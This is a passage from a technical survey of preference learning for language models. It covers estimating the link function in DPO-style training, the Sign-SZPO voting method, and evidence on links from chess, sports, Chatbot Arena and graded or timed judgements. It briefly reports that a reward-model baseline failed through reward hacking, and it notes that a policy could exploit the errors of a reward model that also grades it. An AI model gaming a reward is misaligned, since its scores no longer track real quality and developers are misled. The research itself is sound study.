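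Each simulated prompt was a vector of 20 independent, normally distributed numbers, and the policy chose among 10 actions. A randomly initialised network with two hidden layers of 32 units defined the true reward, and the policies had the same architecture. Kallus trained on 1,000 comparisons, repeated this 1,000 times and measured the average reward at a divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well with the logistic link. DPO got worse as the shift grew. Pairs-of-pairs DPO did too, although small shifts had little effect on it. The profiled method performed less well overall, but its performance hardly changed with the shift. The orthogonalised method did best at every shift.

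This is a favourable setting for the theory. The true reward comes from a policy that the network can represent, so realizability holds by construction. Ten actions per prompt also provide many chains of responses. Both likelihood methods started from a short run of DPO, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work if trained from scratch.

In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-0.6B, lightly fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, generated two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the responses, and Kallus simulated choices from the score gaps using the same family of links, apart from the factor of 4. As in the first experiment, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO's performance fell more than the others' as the link moved further from logistic. But the two likelihood methods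 were noisier here, and pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable alternative.

Kallus ran only four replications and recommends reading the results qualitatively. Training was also very short. The 100 gradient steps used four comparisons each, so at most 400 of the 5,000 choices. Kallus scored the policies on 64 prompts from the same set. Because each prompt has only two responses, no prompt has a chain of its own, and the spacing of the rewards has to come from how the network generalises between prompts.

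Neither experiment can show that these methods suit human preferences. Every simulated choice uses the same link, which is the assumption most in doubt when annotators disagree or some prompts are noisier than others. In the Qwen experiment, the same reward model both generates the choices and grades the result, so a policy that exploits its mistakes would get a high score. The experiments do show that a wrong link can hurt DPO even when everything else about the model is right.

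### Voting between a policy and a perturbed copy

Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* doesn't estimate a reward or a link at all. It changes the policy slightly at random and asks evaluators whether the change helped. Each round works as follows:

1. Add μv to the policy's weights, where v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and μ is a small step size.
2. Generate D outputs from the current policy and D from the perturbed one, and ask an evaluator which batch is better on average. Repeat this N times.
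3. Take a majority vote. If the perturbed policy wins, move the weights a short distance along v, and otherwise move them the opposite way.

To see why this works, let V be the policy's average reward and g the gradient of V with respect to the weights. For a small μ, the perturbation changes V by about μ(g·v), so a correct vote gives the sign of g·v. The step goes along v if this sign is positive and against v if it is negative, so its component along g is never negative. This component averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, while v has a length of about √d for a policy with d weights. With 6,000 weights, only about 1% of each step's length is along g, and the rest is random movement that has to average out.

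Zhang and Ying prove that after T rounds the typical size of the gradient is at most of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

up to logarithms. H is the length of an episode, which also limits the total reward, and F′(0) is the slope of the link at zero, which is larger for more discerning evaluators. The last term, ε_D, is the size of advantage that batches of D outputs can reliably reveal. If it is negligible, the best division of n votes between rounds and repetitions gives an error of order n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many votes. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training may have stopped at a local optimum.

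The batch size D matters because a majority can prefer the worse policy. In an example from *Sign-SZPO*, one policy always earns a reward of 1. Suppose the other earns 2 with probability 0.2, 5 with probability 0.16 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. If evaluators always pick the higher reward, the second policy wins only 36% of single comparisons, and more votes make the wrong decision more certain. With batches of ten, it wins about 60% of the time, because averaging makes the rewards less skewed.

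The shape of the link matters here too, although the algorithm never uses it. With a linear link, the expected vote follows the average reward exactly, and single outputs are enough. In general, Zhang and Ying prove that ε_D is at most of order H/√D, so halving this bound requires batches four times as large. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average over many outputs. Judging which of two sets of ten long answers is better overall would be slow and probably unreliable.

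Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using policies with about 6,000 weights. They compared it with several methods that assume a logistic link, including ZPG, which perturbs the policy in the same way but uses the link to estimate the size of each improvement. The final rewards, averaged over 50 runs, were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic link | HalfCheetah, linear link | Hopper, logistic link | Hopper, linear link |
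|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The comparison between Sign-SZPO and ZPG is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in how they use the votes. ZPG does slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the link it assumes is right, and worse when that link is wrong. The reward model fails under both links, so we can learn little from its poor results about the harm from a wrong link. Zhang and Ying attribute those results to reward hacking.

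The feedback was also less noisy than one pair of outputs per round would suggest, because 101 simulated evaluators judged each pair. If each evaluator is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The robots' movements were also nearly deterministic, which limits the problem of skewed rewards. In another test on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the policy improved faster when each round used up to 64 pairs.

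For language models, another drawback is that the method can't learn from a stored preference dataset, because every round needs fresh judgements of the current policy and a new perturbed copy. Its main advantage is that it never needs the gradient of the reward. Its theory also covers tasks with random consequences, where DPO's formula for the best policy no longer holds.

### Obstacles in a real language model

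Realizability is a strong assumption for a fine-tuned model. Developers often save memory by training only a small set of added weights, as Kallus does with Qwen, which restricts the policies the model can represent. If the best policy is not among them, the choices still follow an unknown link applied to that policy's index, but no available policy has that index. Each of Kallus's methods then converges to the best approximation by its own criterion. These approximations can differ, and an index that predicts choices well may still give a poor policy. Kallus leaves a theory of this case to future work.

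The data also have to cover the relevant responses. Kallus assumes that annotators might see any two of the reference model's responses. That would be enough with a very large dataset, but in a realistic one most possible responses never appear, including rare ones that training may make common.

Rescaling the trained policy to the divergence budget looks easier, because it involves a single number. With m held-out prompts, it adds an error of order √(log m/m), or about 0.08 for 1,000 prompts before constants. Generating text from the rescaled policy is harder, because the exact policy reweights whole responses, while a language model generates one token at a time. Kallus therefore rescales the probabilities of each next token, which ignores how that token affects the rest of the response.

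Suppose the reference model starts with A or B equally often. A has one continuation, and B has two equally likely ones. Training keeps A and B equally likely but makes B's first continuation nine times as likely as its second. If the developer doubles all the log ratios, the exact policy starts with B 62% of the time, because B leads to a strongly favoured response. Rescaling token by token leaves B at 50%. The error from token-by-token rescaling is small when the trained policy stays close to the reference model.

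Training is less stable because the link keeps changing with the policy. The orthogonalised method stores indices from earlier versions of the policy, and Kallus doesn't recompute them. To prevent flat gradients in the Qwen experiment, Kallus mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the estimated link for both likelihood methods, so neither was completely free of the usual assumption. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with graded choices, such as "slightly better" and "much better", when a reward model has to learn the thresholds between grades along with the reward.

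Kallus suggests a simpler procedure, which is to train a policy, estimate the link once from its indices, and then train again with that link fixed. The second stage would look like ordinary DPO with a different loss. Kallus hasn't proved a rate for this procedure, partly because a proof would need the first stage to be accurate enough.

Neither Kallus nor Zhang and Ying tested their methods on human choices, and Zhang and Ying name real preference feedback as future work. The closest evidence is the sign estimator's test on human-feedback datasets. That method doesn't estimate a link, so the test doesn't show whether learning the link would improve a language model trained on human choices.

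## Evidence on the link in real comparison data

Games and sports are convenient for estimating the link because the same competitors meet many times. Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov (2018), in *A New and Flexible Approach to the Analysis of Paired Comparison Data*, studied roughly 119,000 games among 186 chess programs, each playing about 32 games against each of 40 opponents. They dropped the draws, assumed that the inverse of the link is a polynomial, and estimated it together with the programs' strengths. The estimated curve stopped changing much once the polynomial had degree seven and the data included 60 programs.

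Suppose program a beats b as often as b beats c. The estimated link and the logistic link then predict different results for a against c:

| a beats b, and b beats c | a beats c, logistic link | a beats c, estimated link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The two links match for close contests, but the estimated link is much flatter when one program is far stronger. A normal link would fit even worse, because it predicts 0.85 and 0.995 in the last two rows. Under the estimated link, a 92% win rate implies twice the strength gap of a 90% win rate, while under the logistic link it implies a gap only 1.11 times as large. Oliveira and colleagues compared the curves by eye, without a formal test, though these differences are large.

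Smaller differences between links are hard to detect. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) derives a family of links from a model in which two competitors score points at random and the first to reach r points wins. Setting r to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows the link approaches Thurstone's normal one. Stern later found that members of this family fitted several sports datasets almost equally well. A likely reason is that their predictions are so similar. If a beats b and b beats c 70% of the time, the logistic link predicts that a beats c 84.5% of the time and the normal link predicts 85.3%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 15,000 contests between a and c to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The same test would need only about 200 contests to distinguish the chess programs' 77% from the logistic link's prediction.

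Better predictions from a learned link don't always mean the logistic link is wrong. Yamasaki fitted the isotonic model described earlier to one season each of Premier League football (380 matches), Major League Baseball (2,430 games) and men's tennis (2,944 matches among 457 players). In football and baseball, the learned link predicted unseen pairings better than the logistic link only when the training set was small. Yamasaki saw the same pattern in simulations and attributes it to overfitting by the Bradley-Terry model. In tennis, the improvement held over a wider range of training sizes, which may indicate a wrong link.

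Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025), in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, also studied tennis. They used matches from 2021 and 2022 to estimate the win probability as a flexible function of both players' skills, then simulated bets on matches in 2023 and 2024 using only win-loss records. The bets made a profit against a bookmaker's odds, while bets based on the Bradley-Terry model did only slightly better than random ones. However, betting profits over a single two-year period are a noisy measure.

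They fitted the same kind of model to 11 datasets from sports, academic hiring and animal behaviour, and concluded that the win probability does not depend only on the difference in skill. But they measured skill as a percentile. If strengths are normally distributed, the gap in strength between the 89th and 99th percentiles is more than four times the gap between the 50th and 60th. The same difference in percentiles would then give different win probabilities even under a shared link, so their finding doesn't rule out a shared link.

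### Random answers

One simple alternative to the logistic link allows for some answers that have nothing to do with the reward. When Christiano and co-authors trained agents from human comparisons in 2017, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This gives the link

F(t) = 0.05 + 0.9·σ(t),

so the better option never wins more than 95% of the time. It also limits the loss from any one choice to −log 0.05, or about 3, so a few careless answers on very unequal pairs can't dominate training.

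Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, estimated the random share from data instead of fixing it. They found little evidence that it is above zero in their six sports and games datasets, which include 23,477 Scrabble matches and 29,397 tennis matches. They found strong evidence of a random share in many of the social hierarchy datasets, such as dominance contests among mice. Their model predicted a held-out 20% of the contests at least as well as every alternative on all 15 datasets, within statistical uncertainty.

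The sports results don't rule out random outcomes, because close contests contain almost no information about the random share. For small reward gaps, a link with some random answers looks nearly the same as a flatter logistic curve. At a gap of 1, the higher-reward option wins with probability 0.708 under a link with 10% random answers and 0.711 under a logistic link with the same slope at zero. Telling them apart at that gap would take about 180,000 comparisons. At a gap of 4, the probabilities are 0.934 and 0.973, and about 180 comparisons are enough. A developer who wants to estimate the random share should therefore include some pairs with an obvious winner.

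Random answers don't fully explain the chess results. Assuming that 15% of answers are random reproduces the 92% in the last row of the table, but it predicts 83% in the middle row, where the actual figure is 77%.

### Testing whether any shared link fits

One can also test for a shared link without estimating it, using the conditions on choice probabilities explained earlier. The label counts below use the same standard as before, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting each difference:

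| Condition | What a violation rules out | Example of a violation | Labels needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No majority cycles | Any reward under the median restriction | a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 60% of the time | About 190 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Any reward with a shared increasing link | c beats b 60% and b beats a 90% of the time, but c beats a only 60% | About 190 for c against b, 30 for the others |
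| Quadruple condition | Any reward with a shared increasing link | a beats b 75% and c beats d 62.5% of the time, but a beats c 87.5% and b always beats d | About 210 |

The last example, the one about cars from earlier, satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the quadruple condition can detect failures of a shared link that the other two conditions miss. It also avoids the problem with percentiles because it compares choice probabilities directly and needs no scale for skill.

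A large dataset contains many sets of four responses, and some will appear to violate the condition by chance. An analyst can guard against this by using half the labels to find apparent violations and the other half to test them. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develop formal tests for the narrower questions of whether comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model or a model with another specified link.

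An analyst can plot choice frequency against the fitted reward difference without repeated labels for the same pair. The analyst sorts comparisons by their fitted difference, divides them into groups and compares the share of wins in each group with the model's prediction. With 1,000 comparisons in a group and a win rate near 70%, the analyst can reliably detect errors of about four percentage points. The comparisons should be held out from training, because an overfitted model exaggerates reward differences and makes the link look too flat.

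A close fit to the logistic curve is weak evidence that the learned rewards are right. In the earlier example of confusing legal analyses and clear short answers, both pairs would lie exactly on the curve, even though logistic training ranks their reward gaps in the wrong order.

### Votes between language models

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including one of 1.49 million votes between 129 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They split each dataset in half, built extra features from one half, and checked whether these improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half.

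For most of the datasets, Tang and colleagues used the two competitors' scores from the first half as the extra features. They report overwhelming rejections of the Bradley-Terry model for games such as chess and Go, but these features can't reveal a wrong link. The fitted rewards can already account for the difference between the two scores, and the sum can't help because they randomised which competitor came first. The large test statistics therefore probably have another cause, such as fits that had not fully converged. With these features, the test did not reject the Bradley-Terry model on Chatbot Arena.

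They then tried features that can represent cycles and other departures from a single score, and with these the test rejected the model on Chatbot Arena, with a reported p-value of 0.001. The test statistic of 73.1 corresponds to a tiny gain in log-likelihood, about 0.00005 per vote, while the average loss is about 0.66. A further test, which used ratings updated after each vote, also rejected the model, but changes in the voters or their prompts over time would also lead to a rejection.

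The small departure had little effect on predictions. Elo ratings, which adjust a Bradley-Terry score after every game, had an average loss of 0.6607 on the Arena votes. A more flexible system that gives each model several scores and allows cycles had a loss of 0.6611. Flexible systems did better than Elo in the card game Hearthstone, where 27 types of deck had played over 4,600 games each on average, but worse in tennis, with about 50 matches per player. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of data, since a flexible system has more to learn and needs more games to outperform Elo.

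Arena results provide little evidence about the link for individual responses. Each vote between two models involves a new prompt and new responses, so the win rate averages over many different reward gaps. Win rates could look nearly logistic even if the link for individual responses is not, or vice versa.

Arena voters can also declare a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that existing tie models had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Letting tie patterns vary between pairs of chatbots cut these errors by two orders of magnitude. If all voters declared a tie whenever they perceived a difference below one fixed threshold, and the noise were the same for every pair, the tie rate would depend only on the gap between the chatbots' scores. The flexible model's better fit suggests that the tie rate depends on more than this gap, although extra parameters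 always improve the fit to some extent.

### Graded preferences

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response can reveal the spacing of rewards even when each prompt has only two responses. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, models scales that distinguish weak, moderate and strong preferences. Suppose an annotator calls response a "better" when the perceived advantage is above zero and "much better" when it is above a threshold c. With a reward gap of d,

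P(at least "better") = F(d) and P("much better") = F(d − c).

If annotators call a "much better" exactly half the time in some pair, the gap must be c, because F(0) = 1/2. If they call a at least "better" 73% of the time in that same pair, then F(c) = 0.73. In another pair where they call a "much better" 73% of the time, the gap is 2c, so the share of "better" or "much better" answers gives F(2c). Repeating this gives the link's values at equally spaced gaps, without needing a third response to any prompt. A finer rating scale makes the spacing smaller.

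The argument requires the same noise and the same threshold for every comparison. Annotators may differ in when they choose "much better", and the same annotator may choose it more readily for code than for poetry. The Arena results on ties suggest that a single threshold is unrealistic.

*ResponseRank* divides comparisons into groups, for example by annotator, and makes the weaker assumption that a stronger signal means a larger reward gap only within a group. The signal can be a rating, a response time or the level of agreement between annotators. Choice probabilities also rank reward gaps under a common link, but estimating them takes many labels per pair, while a reliable strength signal can rank the gaps with one label per pair. If the gaps are varied enough, their ranking determines the spacing of the rewards, by the earlier argument from additivity.

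In practice the signals are noisy, and *ResponseRank* assumes a particular form for the noise. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. Training maximises the probability of this ranking under a model that fills each place in turn, choosing among the remaining items with probability proportional to the exponential of the predicted reward gap. For a group with a single comparison, this is ordinary logistic training. The method therefore uses more information than binary choices contain, but it still makes assumptions about the link.

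Grades may be less useful if a developer only needs a ranking. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary feedback can recover a ranking better than graded comparisons do.

### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed how response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. Let v be the advantage of response a over b as the annotator perceives it in one judgement, including noise. The annotator picks a if v is positive, and decides faster when v is further from zero. The annotator therefore picks a within t seconds when v is above some level, which is higher for shorter t. We can therefore recover the distribution of v from the times, up to an unknown distortion of its scale.

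This can be enough to determine which response is better on average. In the earlier example of a joke that offends a minority, offended annotators who value response a four points below b choose b quickly, and the developer can see from these fast choices that the majority vote may be misleading. If they value a only 0.4 points below b, they choose more slowly than the majority. Response a then has at least as many votes as b at every time limit, which implies that its average advantage is positive.

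Response times can also rank reward gaps when the noise differs between pairs. If the noise has median zero, v exceeds the true gap in half of all judgements. The developer can therefore find the time by which a has been chosen in half of all judgements, where the total includes judgements for b. The earlier this time, the larger the gap. This method would correctly rank the two gaps in the example of the legal analyses and short answers.

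That result assumes that the same perceived advantage leads to the same response time in both pairs, but people need longer to read two legal analyses than two short answers. The assumption is more plausible if the developer compares times only between texts of similar length read by the same annotator. But then the developer can't use the times to compare gaps from different annotators or from texts of different lengths.

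*ResponseRank* tested this kind of grouping with simulated response times, in which each group had its own typical speed. It matched the accuracy of logistic training with 61% to 83% as much data, and shuffling the response times removed the benefit. The simulated choices were either noise-free or followed a logistic link, so the experiment shows that response times can reduce the amount of data needed, but it does not show that they correct for a wrong link.
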